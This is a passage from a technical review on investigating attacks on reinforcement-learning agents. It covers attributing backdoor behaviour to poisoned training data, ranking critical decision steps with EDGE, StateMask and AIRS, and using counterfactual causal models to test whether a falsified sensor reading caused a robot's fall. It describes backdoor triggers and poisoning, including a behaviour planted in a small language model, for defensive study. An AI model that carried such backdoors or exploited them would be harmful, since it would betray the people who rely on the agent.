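In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (2023), Deshmukh and colleagues remove groups of trajectories from the data used in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. According to the reproducibility study *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), the procedure turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, sorts similar trajectories into clusters and builds reduced datasets that each leave out one cluster. Training a new agent on each reduced dataset shows which decisions change. The datasets came from a grid world, three Atari games and a simulated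 running robot.

Clustering trajectories could expose the poisoned ones if they formed a cluster of their own. But a trajectory with nine altered pixels in a few frames looks much like a clean one, so the poisoned trajectories might be spread over many clusters, in which case removing any single cluster would leave the backdoor in place. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that a long trajectory can contain several behaviours, and they attribute decisions to shorter segments instead. That seems better suited to a trigger that appears only briefly.

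Online learning, in which an agent learns from its own current experience, complicates tracing further because the agent's policy generates its later training data. Suppose an early poisoned episode teaches the corridor robot to turn left when its battery reads 77%. Without that episode, the robot would have different parameters, visit the stairwell less often, and learn from different episodes from then on.

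*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) limits the problem to one round of training, in which the agent collects a batch of experience and updates its policy. As *D'BEAST* (2026) explains, methods of this kind compare gradients. If $g(z)$ is the contribution of record $z$ to the update, a simple score is

$$\text{score}(z) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) \cdot g(z)$$

A positive score means that the record pushed the policy towards taking action $a$ on observation $o$. According to *RL-IF* (2026), the scores in *A Snapshot of Influence* identified harmful training steps, and filtering these out made learning more efficient. But the scores leave out a record's effects on later rounds. RL-IF estimates what would have happened over several rounds without the record. It divides the record's influence into an optimisation effect, which acts through parameter updates, and a sampling effect,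 which acts through the data the policy later collects.

A filter that looks for experience that harms learning could easily miss a backdoor, because the attacker designs the poisoned data to leave normal performance intact. The investigator has to measure how much the training data influenced the harmful behaviour, which requires the trigger or at least a recorded case in which it worked.

D'BEAST, which studies driving agents, replays a fixed training log and removes either a whole update or only the penalty within it. A similar replay could restore the true rewards in a poisoned log and leave everything else unchanged, to test whether the false rewards caused the backdoor behaviour. Because the log is fixed, this replay would not capture any effect of the true rewards on which data the agent collected.

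A direct test of these methods would plant a behaviour, record which training experience caused it and check whether attribution finds that experience. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) did this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, during online reinforcement learning. The results are discouraging. Ranking the training steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the planted behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance and matched or beat the best method aimed at the behaviour in two of three training runs. Once the behaviour was well established, the fluency of the model's text predicted it at least as well as any gradient method. After Nautiyal controlled for fluency, the results for individual samples changed from run to run.

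An attribution score well above chance could therefore mean only that the method found large updates. Before concluding that particular data caused the behaviour, an investigator should compare the score with that of a ranking by gradient size and repeat the analysis over several training runs. Nautiyal's model learned a planted behaviour in text, so it is still unclear how well attribution would find the stamped frames that cause a backdoor like TrojDRL's.

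## Which decisions determined the outcome?

An agent may take hundreds of actions in an episode, of which only a few decide the result. SHINE therefore looks for a trigger only at the steps that seem to have lost the game. Most methods for finding such critical steps come from research on explaining agents' behavior. They work the same way whether or not anyone attacked the agent, so they can show which steps were critical to the outcome but not whether an attacker was involved.

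### The gap between the best and worst actions

The simplest measure of how critical a state is takes the difference between the values of its best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) credits this kind of measure to Torrey and Taylor (2013) and Huang and colleagues (2018), and counts a state as critical if the gap exceeds a threshold. Lin and colleagues' strategically timed attack applies the same idea to action probabilities.

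Suppose the corridor robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the charging bay and −50 for falling down the stairs. In an open stretch of corridor, every action is worth about 10, because the robot can still reach the bay after a small detour. At the entrance to the side passage, driving on is worth 10 and turning left is worth −50. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical robot with ten possible actions at that entrance, only one of which leads to the stairs.

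| State | Action values | Best minus worst | Best minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 10.2, 10.0, 9.9 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Side passage, two actions | 10, −50 | 60 | 60 |
| Side passage, ten actions | 10 (nine times), −50 | 60 | 6.7 |

The first gap measures the harm an attacker can do by forcing the worst action, and the second measures the average harm from a random mistake. In the last state, the first gap is large and the second is fairly small, so the state is dangerous under attack but fairly safe otherwise. Most of the methods below test steps with random actions, so they could underestimate how dangerous such states are under attack.

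*CARL* (2025), a training method for language-model agents, instead resamples the action from the agent's own policy and measures the standard deviation of the final reward. In its tests, over half the states had almost no effect on the outcome, while around 10% had a standard deviation above 0.4. This measure depends on how confident the policy is. In the two-action state, the standard deviation is 30 if the policy picks each action half the time, but only 6 if it picks the right one 99% of the time. An attacker can force the action the policy almost never takes, so a low score doesn't mean the state is safe from attack.

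A single bad action may also do little harm where several in a row would be fatal, as with the backdoored agents in Guo and Huang's tests. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore defines criticality over $n$ consecutive steps starting at time $t$:

$$c(t, n; \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[R_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{U}}[R_\gamma]$$

Here $R_\gamma$ is the total discounted reward. In the second term, the agent takes random actions for those $n$ steps and follows its policy before and after. Estimating this quantity requires many replays, so *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a measure that needs less computation and tends to rise with it. The paper uses this measure to estimate a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can probably tolerate. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of decisions with the smallest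 margins contained 47% of the agent's losses.

All of these measures need the true state, because action values computed from the false reading at step 4 would make the robot's wrong turn look correct.

### EDGE

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the investigator has only recorded states, actions and rewards, without the Q-function or the policy network. It learns to predict an episode's final reward from this record and ranks the steps by their weight in the prediction. A recurrent encoder summarises the episode up to each step, and a Gaussian process turns each summary $h_t$ into a number $f_t$ by comparing steps and whole episodes. A linear predictor then combines these numbers into the predicted reward, $\hat{y} = \sum_t w_t f_t$, where $w_t$ is the weight used to rank step $t$. The similarity of two summaries is $k(h, h') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(h - h')^\top \Theta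 (h - h')\right)$, which is 1 for identical summaries and falls towards 0 as they get farther apart, at a rate set by the matrix $\Theta$. Comparing whole episodes matters because episodes of the same agent often fall into groups, such as games won in the same way. SHINE and PolicyGuard both use EDGE's model.

For games that end in a win or a loss, the predictor has a separate set of weights for each result. Training adjusts all three parts together to maximise

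$$\mathbb{E}_{q(f)}[\log p(y \mid f)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(u) \,\|\, p(u)\right)$$

The first term favours accurate predictions of the final reward $y$. The second keeps the estimated values $u$ at the inducing points close to the Gaussian process prior.

In EDGE, Guo and colleagues put the weights at the end of the model so that the weighted sum is the prediction. An attention layer, a common alternative, weights the inputs before another network processes them. Because that network can use the inputs in any way, the attention weights may not reflect what determined the prediction.

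However, each time step has the same weight in every episode. If step 84 of a Pong game has a high weight, it keeps that weight even when the ball is far from the paddle. This suits games that tend to unfold alike, but an attack may cause a failure at a step that rarely matters. Guo and colleagues suggest looking within an episode for steps that closely resemble the globally important ones, or using a small network to compute new weights for each episode.

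A large weight also doesn't mean a large contribution in a particular episode. A step with a weight of 2 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.2 to the prediction. A step with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1.5 contributes 0.75 but ranks lower by weight.

### Testing a ranking with random actions

Guo and colleagues check a ranking by changing the agent's actions at the top steps. They can't simply edit the recorded actions, because a different action would have led to different later states. Instead, they take the K highest-ranked steps and find the longest consecutive run among them. They replay the episode up to the start of that run, make the agent act randomly until its end, and then let the policy finish the game. The fidelity score is

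$$\log \frac{l}{T} - \log \frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

where $l$ is the length of the run, $T$ the length of the episode, $d$ the change in final reward and $d_{\max}$ the largest possible change. A lower score is better, because it means that a short run had a large effect. For example, 10 random steps out of 200 that reverse the result score −3.0, while 40 steps that cause half the maximum change score −0.9.

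EDGE was tested on Pong and two games between simulated humanoids, You-Shall-Not-Pass and the penalty shootout Kick-And-Defend. It was compared with recurrent networks explained by gradient saliency, Rudder, which divides the predicted reward among steps, and two kinds of network that weight their own inputs. EDGE had the best fidelity in every game and for every K.

A second test checked whether the ranking carries over to new games. The researchers picked the 30 steps that were most often critical in 2,000 games that the agent won, then forced random actions at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points when EDGE chose the steps and by 30 when the best alternative method did. In the other two games, EDGE's lead was about 1 point in one and 2 in the other, less than the variation between repeated runs.

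### StateMask

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network, the mask, instead of predicting rewards from a fixed set of recorded episodes. The mask is trained to find the steps at which the agent can act randomly without changing its expected reward. The remaining steps are critical. In Pong, for example, the agent can do almost anything while the ball is moving towards the opponent.

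At each step, the mask reads the state and outputs $m_t = 0$ to keep the agent's action or $m_t = 1$ to replace it with a random one. Let $\eta(\bar{\pi})$ be the original agent's expected total reward and $\eta(\pi_\theta)$ that of the agent with the mask, whose parameters are $\theta$. The objective and constraint are

$$\min_\theta \left| \eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\bar{\pi}) \right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[m_t] \ge c$$

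The constraint requires the mask to randomise the agent's action in at least a share $c$ of the steps. Without it, the mask could keep every action and leave the reward unchanged. A step's importance is the probability that the mask keeps the agent's action at that step.

Training could alternately raise and lower the masked agent's reward without settling. Cheng and colleagues prevent this by limiting each update so that the new reward lies between the old one, $\eta_{\text{old}}$, and $2\eta(\bar{\pi}) - \eta_{\text{old}}$, where $\eta(\bar{\pi})$ is the original agent's reward. If the original agent earns 0.9 and the masked agent 0.6, the next version must earn between 0.6 and 1.2, so it can't end up farther from 0.9. In practice, the training algorithm only approximates this limit and replaces the constraint with a bonus for randomised steps. Cheng and colleagues set the bonus to zero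 in five of their ten games, which removes the incentive to randomise, but they report that its size made little difference to fidelity in Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass.

The mask changed the agents' expected rewards by 5.2% on average and by at most 15%, in the card game DouDizhu. Cheng and colleagues compared methods by forcing random actions at 10% of the steps. The table shows how many percentage points the agent's winning rate fell. Value-max picks the states with the highest value $V(s)$, and LazyMDP picks states where the best action is worth much more than the average one.

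| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| Connect 4 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| DouDizhu | 0.3 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |

In Pong, changing the agent's actions at 10% of steps almost guaranteed a loss when StateMask selected the steps, but had almost no effect when value-max did. This is probably because value-max selects high-value states, where the agent may already be winning whichever action it takes. The choice of steps matters less as more actions are changed. At 30% of steps, value-max reduced the winning rate by 70 percentage points in Pong and was as effective as StateMask in You-Shall-Not-Pass.

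StateMask also had the best fidelity scores in all ten games, but the test favours it. The mask is trained to find where random actions change the reward, which is what the fidelity test measures, whereas EDGE is trained without random replacements. EDGE's results also vary with the set-up. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the agent lost 35 points when Guo and colleagues attacked it at the steps EDGE picked, but fewer than 3 in the StateMask paper's attack.

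Minimising the *difference* in reward is important for investigating failures, because an attacked agent makes bad decisions and an investigator needs those to be labelled important. Cheng and colleagues also trained a mask to maximise the reward. With a weak agent, such a mask can randomise the worst decisions, since a random action may do better, and so label them unimportant. In the board game Breakthrough, this mask changed a half-trained agent's expected reward by 29%, compared with 13% for StateMask.

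StateMask can miss critical decisions if their effects cancel out, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose randomising a good action lowers the expected reward by 10 and randomising a bad one raises it by 10. The mask can randomise both without changing the expected reward, so neither looks critical.

The method also needs a simulator and an agent that plays reasonably well. *A Snapshot of Influence* argues that this makes the method unsuitable for agents that are still learning, although the method kept its lead in fidelity on agents taken from halfway through training. Attack investigations face a harder problem, because the mask learns from the states visited during its training. The clean corridor robot never enters the side passage, so a mask trained on that robot would have little experience of the state at step 5.

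### Explaining individual runs with AIRS

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *AIRS*, wanted to explain individual episodes in security applications. AIRS predicts the final reward as EDGE does, but a network computes the weights from the episode itself:

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_t \theta(x_t)\, g(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is a recurrent network's summary of the episode up to step $t$, $g$ condenses it into a single number, and the importance of the step is the size of its weight $\theta(x_t)$. An extra training term encourages similar explanations for similar episodes. AIRS also discards time steps whose states correlate weakly with the final reward across many episodes. This filtering improved fidelity, but it could hide an attack, because one unusual episode hardly affects a correlation computed over many.

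Yu and colleagues tested AIRS on agents for driving a car, disguising malware, selfish cryptocurrency mining and spreading through a company's network. Their measure of fidelity compares the chosen steps with randomly selected ones:

$$\text{RRD} = \frac{|R_{\text{select}} - R_{\text{origin}}|}{|R_{\text{random}} - R_{\text{origin}}|}$$

If taking random actions at the chosen steps reduces the reward from 100 to 40, and taking them at randomly selected steps reduces it from 100 to 80, the relative reward difference (RRD) is 60/20, or 3. An RRD of 1 means that the ranking is no better than chance. Cheng and colleagues' comparison has no random-step baseline, so their table doesn't show how much damage would result from choosing 10% of steps at random.

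AIRS had the highest RRD in all four applications in tests on the most critical single step or on a run of 5% of the steps. But when Yu and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the driver's actions, or six of the miner's, every method's RRD fell below 1. They suggest that a long stretch of random actions ends these episodes early wherever it occurs. A ranking of steps is therefore most useful for choosing a few for a person to inspect.

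A critical decision can be good or bad. Yu and colleagues replaced the mining agent's action with a random alternative in each of the five states that AIRS selected most often. The average reward rose for two of the states and fell for the other three, so in those three the agent had been acting better than chance.

### Newer ways to find critical steps

*MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends StateMask to several agents that share what they learn. Taking random actions at the steps it chose reduced the reward by 15% in Pong and a driving task, compared with 12% for StateMask and 13% for EDGE. The improvement is small, and the results need checking because the paper also reports an average Pong reward of 22.5, above the standard game's maximum of 21.

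When several agents act together, an investigator may also need to know which of them affected the outcome. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024) tested each method by randomising the action of the agent it ranked highest at each step. StateMask did poorly in this test because it compares time steps rather than agents.

Other recent methods search for critical steps in the runs of language-model agents. *RMSWeb* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of the same web task. Guided by known types of failure, it looks for the last point where the two runs were in matching states but the agent took different actions. Comparing the corridor robot's run with a clean run would point to step 4, where the robot turned instead of driving on. This is close to finding a compromised decision, but two runs can also diverge because the agent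 chose randomly between actions.

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) defines critical states as those where changing the policy would improve performance most. In a task where the agent fetches a key and opens a door, a simpler method marked only the key pickup as critical. The paper's method also marked some earlier states on the way to the key, because the agent's policy was imperfect there. Retraining the agent can therefore change which states are critical.

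*Backward Explanations via Redefinition of Predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) traces an outcome back through a chain of decisions. The method scores an action by how much it raised the probability of a given outcome, compared with the average alternative. It first finds the most important action in the last few steps. The key features of the state before that action then become the outcome to explain. In the robot's case, the search first traces the fall to the decision to keep driving inside the side passage, then traces the robot's presence in that passage to the wrong turn.

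Working backwards keeps the calculation short. If each action can have three results, there are up to 59,049 sequences to consider when looking ten steps ahead, but at most 27 when looking three steps ahead. But the method requires the environment's transition probabilities and a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Finding the key features is also computationally hard, so Saulières and colleagues look for only one sufficient set.

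### A critical step may be clean

The corridor robot's run contains every combination of critical and compromised steps:

| | Critical | Not critical |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised | Step 4: a false reading makes the robot turn | Step 3: a false reading doesn't change its action |
| Clean | Step 5: with a true reading, it drives towards the stairs | Steps 1, 2 and 6 |

Agents have critical steps even when nobody attacks them. *TrajEvolve* (2026) removes one step at a time from a successful run and replays the rest. In a ten-step household task of finding a knife, cleaning it and putting it away, six steps were necessary. Even without an attacker, the Beamrider agent's losses were concentrated at its most critical decisions, so a failure at a critical step is not in itself a sign of an attack.

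In a simulated network intrusion, an agent kept attacking computers it already controlled and never took over the whole network. AIRS identified one step as the most important, and a single random action at that step led the agent to complete its task. Yu and colleagues traced the failure to two probable bugs in the simulator's reward function, which Microsoft, the simulator's developer, acknowledged. An investigator could easily mistake a failure like this for tampering.

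Attacked steps are often harmless. Guo and colleagues examined games of You-Shall-Not-Pass in which an opponent deliberately fell to the ground to confuse the victim. The steps with these falls had the highest weights in a game that the victim lost, but similar falls had much lower weights in a game that it won. Someone who inspected only the critical steps of the second game would have missed the attack.

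How often critical steps are also compromised depends on how the attacker chooses which steps to alter. Suppose that 100 of an episode's 1,000 steps are critical and the attacker alters 20. If the attacker chooses at random, about 2 of the 20 will be critical. An investigator who inspects the 100 critical steps will then find that about 2% are compromised, the same rate as in the rest of the episode. If the attacker alters only critical steps, the investigator will find that 20% are compromised. Lin and colleagues' strategically timed attack targets critical steps in this way, while Zhao and colleagues' time bomb alters a frame several steps before the decision it targets.

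Reward predictors such as EDGE and AIRS can also give high weight to steps that only correlate with the outcome. Every run in which the robot reads (4, 2) ends in a fall, so step 6 predicts the fall perfectly, but no action at that step can prevent it. In a Pong game that the agent lost, EDGE gave the highest ranks to the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues explain that the agent was out of position, which suggests that the decisive mistake came earlier. Random replacement can expose errors like these. If a different action at step 6 never changes the result, then step 6 isn't critical, however much weight the predictor gives it.

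The best available evidence on whether finding critical steps helps locate compromised ones comes from Guo and Huang's comparison of backdoor defences. SHINE's importance weights located triggered steps much better than chance but less accurately than PolicyGuard's uncertainty scores, so unfamiliarity seems to be a better guide than importance to where an attack occurred. The test conditions also favoured SHINE, because the triggers stayed active and made the agents fail. Importance would probably reveal much less about an attack that was brief or did no harm.

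An investigator can start from the critical steps and check the inputs at and before each one. The robot's critical steps are 4 and 5. At step 5 the position reading agrees with the odometry, so the decision to drive on reflects a weakness in the policy. At step 4 the two readings disagree by three cells, and checking back one more step shows the same discrepancy at step 3, where the attack began.

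## How can a corrupted input be shown to have caused the failure?

A false reading just before a bad decision is suspicious, but the robot might have made the same decision with a correct reading, or failed later for some other reason. To show that the reading caused the failure, an investigator has to compare the recorded run with a hypothetical run in which the reading was correct and the circumstances were otherwise the same. This requires a model of how the run unfolded and some knowledge of the chance events that affected it.

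### An episode as a system of equations

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable. The equation computes the variable from the things that influence it and from a noise term, which stands for chance. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use such models to examine individual episodes, building on a proof by Buesing and colleagues that any episode can take this form. Their model has no attacker, but adding one takes only one more variable, the alteration $E_t$:

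$$S_t = f_S(S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, U^S_t), \qquad E_t = f_E(S_t, U^E_t)$$

$$O_t = f_O(S_t, E_t, U^O_t), \qquad A_t = f_A(O_t, U^A_t)$$

The state $S_t$ depends on the previous state and action, the observation $O_t$ depends on the state and the alteration, and the action $A_t$ depends on the observation. For the corridor robot, $U^S_t$ could be wheel slip, $U^O_t$ ordinary sensor noise, and $U^A_t$ the random draw that picks an action from the policy's probabilities. Once all the noise terms have values, the equations determine the whole run. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) also includes a variable for what each agent remembers. An investigator needs this variable whenever earlier readings can influence later actions.

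An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. Setting $E_4 = 0$, for example, restores the robot's reading at step 4. If the investigator then draws fresh noise, the model predicts what would usually happen in new runs. If they keep the noise of the recorded run, the model gives a counterfactual, or what would have happened in that run. Suppose a wheel slipped at step 2 of the recorded run. A new run would probably have no slip, so if the robot survived, the investigator couldn't tell whether the correct reading or the better grip had saved it.

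### Replaying a run with one reading restored

Counterfactual replay has three steps:

1. Read the noise from the log, or infer it from what happened.
2. Restore one reading by setting its alteration to zero.
3. Run the equations forward with the same noise and compare the outcome with the recorded one.

After the restored step, the equations also have to produce new observations, since the recorded ones may no longer apply.

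The original corridor run had no noise, so a single replay showed whether restoring a reading prevented the fall. Now suppose that the wheels sometimes slip and that the policy gives a little weight to the previous reading. An investigator has logs of 100 runs under the same attack, including the noise, and replays each run in three altered versions.

| Readings restored | Share of runs that end in a fall |
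|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Reading 3 | 0.88 |
| Reading 4 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.05 |

The robot falls in 5% of runs even with both readings restored, so the attack raises the failure rate by 85 percentage points. Reading 4 is clearly responsible for most of this increase, since restoring it alone lowers the failure rate by 80 points, while restoring reading 3 alone lowers it by 2. These reductions add up to 82 points. The remaining 3 points arise because reading 3 does more harm when reading 4 is correct than when it is false.

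Shapley values divide the whole 0.85 increase in failure probability between the two false readings. The players are the false readings, and the payoff for any subset of them is the failure probability when only that subset is false. This probability is 0.05 when both readings are correct, 0.10 when only reading 3 is false, 0.88 when only reading 4 is false, and 0.90 when both are false. The table shows how much each reading adds to the failure probability, averaged over the two orders in which the false readings can be introduced.

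| Order | Added by reading 3 | Added by reading 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 3, then reading 4 | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
| Reading 4, then reading 3 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 | 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83 |
| Average | 0.035 | 0.815 |

The averages sum to 0.85, as required by efficiency, one of the axioms that Beechey and colleagues list as defining Shapley values. Exact values take as much computation for many false readings as for many features, so for a long attack an investigator would average over a random sample of orders.

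### When either false reading is enough

Suppose a redesigned robot turns left wherever it detects an opening on its left and at least one of its last two readings was 7. The attacker changes readings 3 and 4 to 7. Cell 3 has no opening on the left, so the robot drives on, but at cell 4 it turns and later falls. If the investigator restores only one of the two readings, the robot still turns at cell 4 because the other is still 7.

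The but-for test, a standard test of causation in law, counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Applied to each reading separately, it finds that neither caused the fall, although the attack obviously did. The Shapley values are more sensible, at 0.5 each. But they would also be 0.5 each for a robot that turned only after two false readings in a row:

| False readings | Either is enough | Both are needed |
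|---|---|---|
| Neither | no fall | no fall |
| Reading 3 only | fall | no fall |
| Reading 4 only | fall | no fall |
| Both | fall | fall |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Correcting one of the two readings saves the robot that fails only when both are corrupted, but it does not help the other robot. The investigator should therefore report the failure rate for each combination of corrupted readings along with the Shapley values.

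The philosophical literature on actual causation tries to repair the but-for test. The most influential definitions come from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In the latest version, as Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic restate it, a set of events is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the events would have prevented the outcome, if certain other variables had kept the values they actually had. These other variables are the contingency, which can be empty.
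3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

For the robot that turns after either false reading, the actual cause of the fall is the pair of readings. Restoring both prevents the fall, but restoring one while holding the other at its false value does not, so each reading is only part of the cause. A but-for test on sets of readings would give the same answer, so the contingency makes no difference here, though it does matter when an attacker has a backup plan.

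### Attackers with a backup plan

Suppose cell 5 has another side passage with stairs, and the attacker will falsify reading 5 if the robot gets past cell 4. In the recorded run, the false reading 4 makes the robot fall at cell 4, so the attacker does not alter reading 5. If the investigator restores reading 4 and lets the attacker react, the robot falls at cell 5 instead, so the false reading 4 was not a cause under the but-for test. It was a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition, because the robot does not fall if the investigator restores reading 4 and keeps reading 5 unaltered, as in the recorded run.

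Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic give an example with the same structure. An assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always poisons it at the second unless it is already poisoned. In this case, the assassin poisons it at the first. The smallest set of actions that passes the but-for test consists of the poisoning and the decision not to poison the water again, though it is odd to count that decision as a cause of the death.

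Whether the attacker should react in a replay therefore depends on what the investigator wants to know. The attacker should keep to the recorded alterations if the question is what caused the recorded fall, but should be free to react to the filter if the question is whether filtering reading 4 would have saved the robot.

The Halpern–Pearl definition also gives odd results. In another of Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic's examples, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or the wine, and an assassin sees the choice and poisons the other drink. If the bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. Under the definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death, because an antidote in the wine would have worked if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have switched to the water, so the bodyguard had no control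 over the outcome. A defender who protects one sensor while an attacker watches is in the same position.

Their own definition starts from a minimal set of actions that passes the but-for test. An action in this set counts as a cause only if the agent who took it would have had the same information in the alternative run. Otherwise it belongs to the contingency. Under this definition, the first poisoning is a cause in the water example, and the bodyguard's action is not a cause in the wine example.

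Researchers simulated a card game between two teams of two players to see how often the definitions disagree. For each of five deck sizes, they used 50 games that the studied team failed to win. In one configuration, the team took 12 actions per game. In most of these games, the Halpern–Pearl definition counted at least 2 actions as parts of causes when they belonged in the contingency, and the but-for definition did so for at least 3. Correcting such errors changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% to 112% in a single game, depending on the responsibility measure, but the typical change was smaller.

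Even a clear definition of cause may not give a simple answer. For a five-round game that ended in a 0–0 draw, one definition yielded 19 different combinations of causes and contingencies, each a minimal set of changes that would have won the game. Similarly, a failure after a long attack may not have a single decisive false reading.

Backup plans also affect measures of responsibility. A common measure, by Chockler and Halpern, divides the number of an agent's actions in a cause by the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. The assassin with a backup plan gets 1/2, because the second chance to poison is in the contingency, while one without gets 1. An attacker who plans more attempts could therefore appear less responsible. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic's measure leaves an agent's own contingency actions out of the total, so both assassins get 1.

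They found the causes by exhaustive search, which is impractical for long episodes. A follow-up, *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023), replaced this search with Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method that Plan2Cleanse uses to look for triggers.

### Why one record fits several causal models

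The replays of the corridor robot relied on a log that contained the noise. Real logs usually don't record how much a wheel slipped or why a passer-by stepped aside. Suppose the investigator knows only that the robot falls in 90 of 100 attacked runs, and in 88 of 100 when reading 3 is correct. How many of the 90 falls would a correct reading 3 have prevented?

With reading 3 restored, 12 runs in 100 end safely. The robot might have survived the attack in up to 10 of these anyway, so restoring reading 3 would have prevented between 2 and 12 of the 90 falls. The probability that reading 3 was necessary for a given fall is therefore between 2% and 13%. Recording more runs will not narrow this range, because it will not show which falls the restoration would have prevented. The same argument gives 89% to 100% for reading 4, so we can be fairly confident that reading 4 was necessary, whatever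 the causal model.

The lower figures are correct if restoring a reading never causes a fall that the false reading would have avoided. This assumption, called monotonicity, is often plausible, but Oberst and Sontag point out that it cannot be tested with data.

They also show how the problem gets worse when there are more than two possible outcomes. In their example, an action leads to one of four states, and an alternative action would have changed the probabilities:

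| Next state | Probability after the actual action | Probability after the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

State 2 occurred. One possible mechanism draws a random number between 0 and 1, divides that range into one segment per state, each as long as the state's probability, and picks the state whose segment contains the number. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, and the same number gives state 3 after the alternative action. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it gives state 4. Both orders produce the same probabilities for each action, but if state 3 is a fall and state 4 is a safe stop, they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the alternative action would have saved the robot.

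State 3 is a strange answer, because the alternative action makes it less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. If state $i$ occurred, the alternative can lead to a different state $j$ only when it multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than the probability of $i$. In the example, only state 4 becomes more likely, so the robot would have ended up in either state 2 or state 4.

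They then give a mechanism that satisfies the condition, the Gumbel-max model:

$$Y = \arg\max_j \left( \log p_j + g_j \right), \qquad g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$$

Each possible state $j$ gets a score equal to the logarithm of its probability $p_j$ plus a noise term $g_j$, which is computed from a random number $u_j$ between 0 and 1. The state with the highest score occurs. To infer the noise, an investigator can draw many sets of noise terms and keep those that give the recorded state the highest score. They then use those sets to recalculate the scores with the probabilities for the alternative action, and find which state scores highest. In the example, state 2 occurs again with a probability of 77%, and state 4 occurs instead with a probability of 23%.

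Counterfactual stability makes the answers more reasonable, but an investigator can't confirm from a record that the Gumbel-max model is the true mechanism, as Oberst and Sontag acknowledge. In *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues instead assume noise monotonicity, meaning that more noise always moves the outcome in the same direction along a fixed order. Both segment mechanisms satisfy this assumption, so the investigator still has to choose the right order.

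They tested the effect of choosing a wrong order in a simulated game whose true causal model they knew. In 500 failed games, they found 854 alternative actions that would each have had at least a 75% chance of leading to success, and estimated how much of each action's effect passed through other agents. Some wrong orders produced large errors, but completely reversing the order did relatively little harm, probably because a reversed order matches the outcomes of the two actions in the same way. The estimates also stayed fairly accurate when the assumed probability that an agent acts at random was wrong by up to 0.05.

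Averages over many runs are more reliable than conclusions about a single run. Oberst and Sontag prove that counterfactual outcomes, averaged over the recorded runs, equal the expected outcomes of new runs. Any causal model with the right probabilities therefore gives the same averages, so the Shapley values of 0.035 and 0.815 don't depend on which model the investigator picks. An engineer can use these values to decide which readings to protect without settling the question of noise, but establishing why one particular robot fell requires settling it.

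### The direct path and the later path

A wrong action can cause a failure by putting the agent in a position where its usual actions are fatal, or by leading to an unfamiliar state in which the agent makes further mistakes. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to separate these two effects.

Let $w$ be the wrong action and $c$ the correct one, and let $Y(x, z)$ be the failure probability if the agent takes action $x$ at the attacked step and afterwards takes the actions it would have taken following $z$. The total effect of the wrong action is then

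$$Y(w,w) - Y(c,c) = \underbrace{[Y(w,w) - Y(w,c)]}_{\text{through later actions}} + \underbrace{[Y(w,c) - Y(c,c)]}_{\text{through the state}}$$

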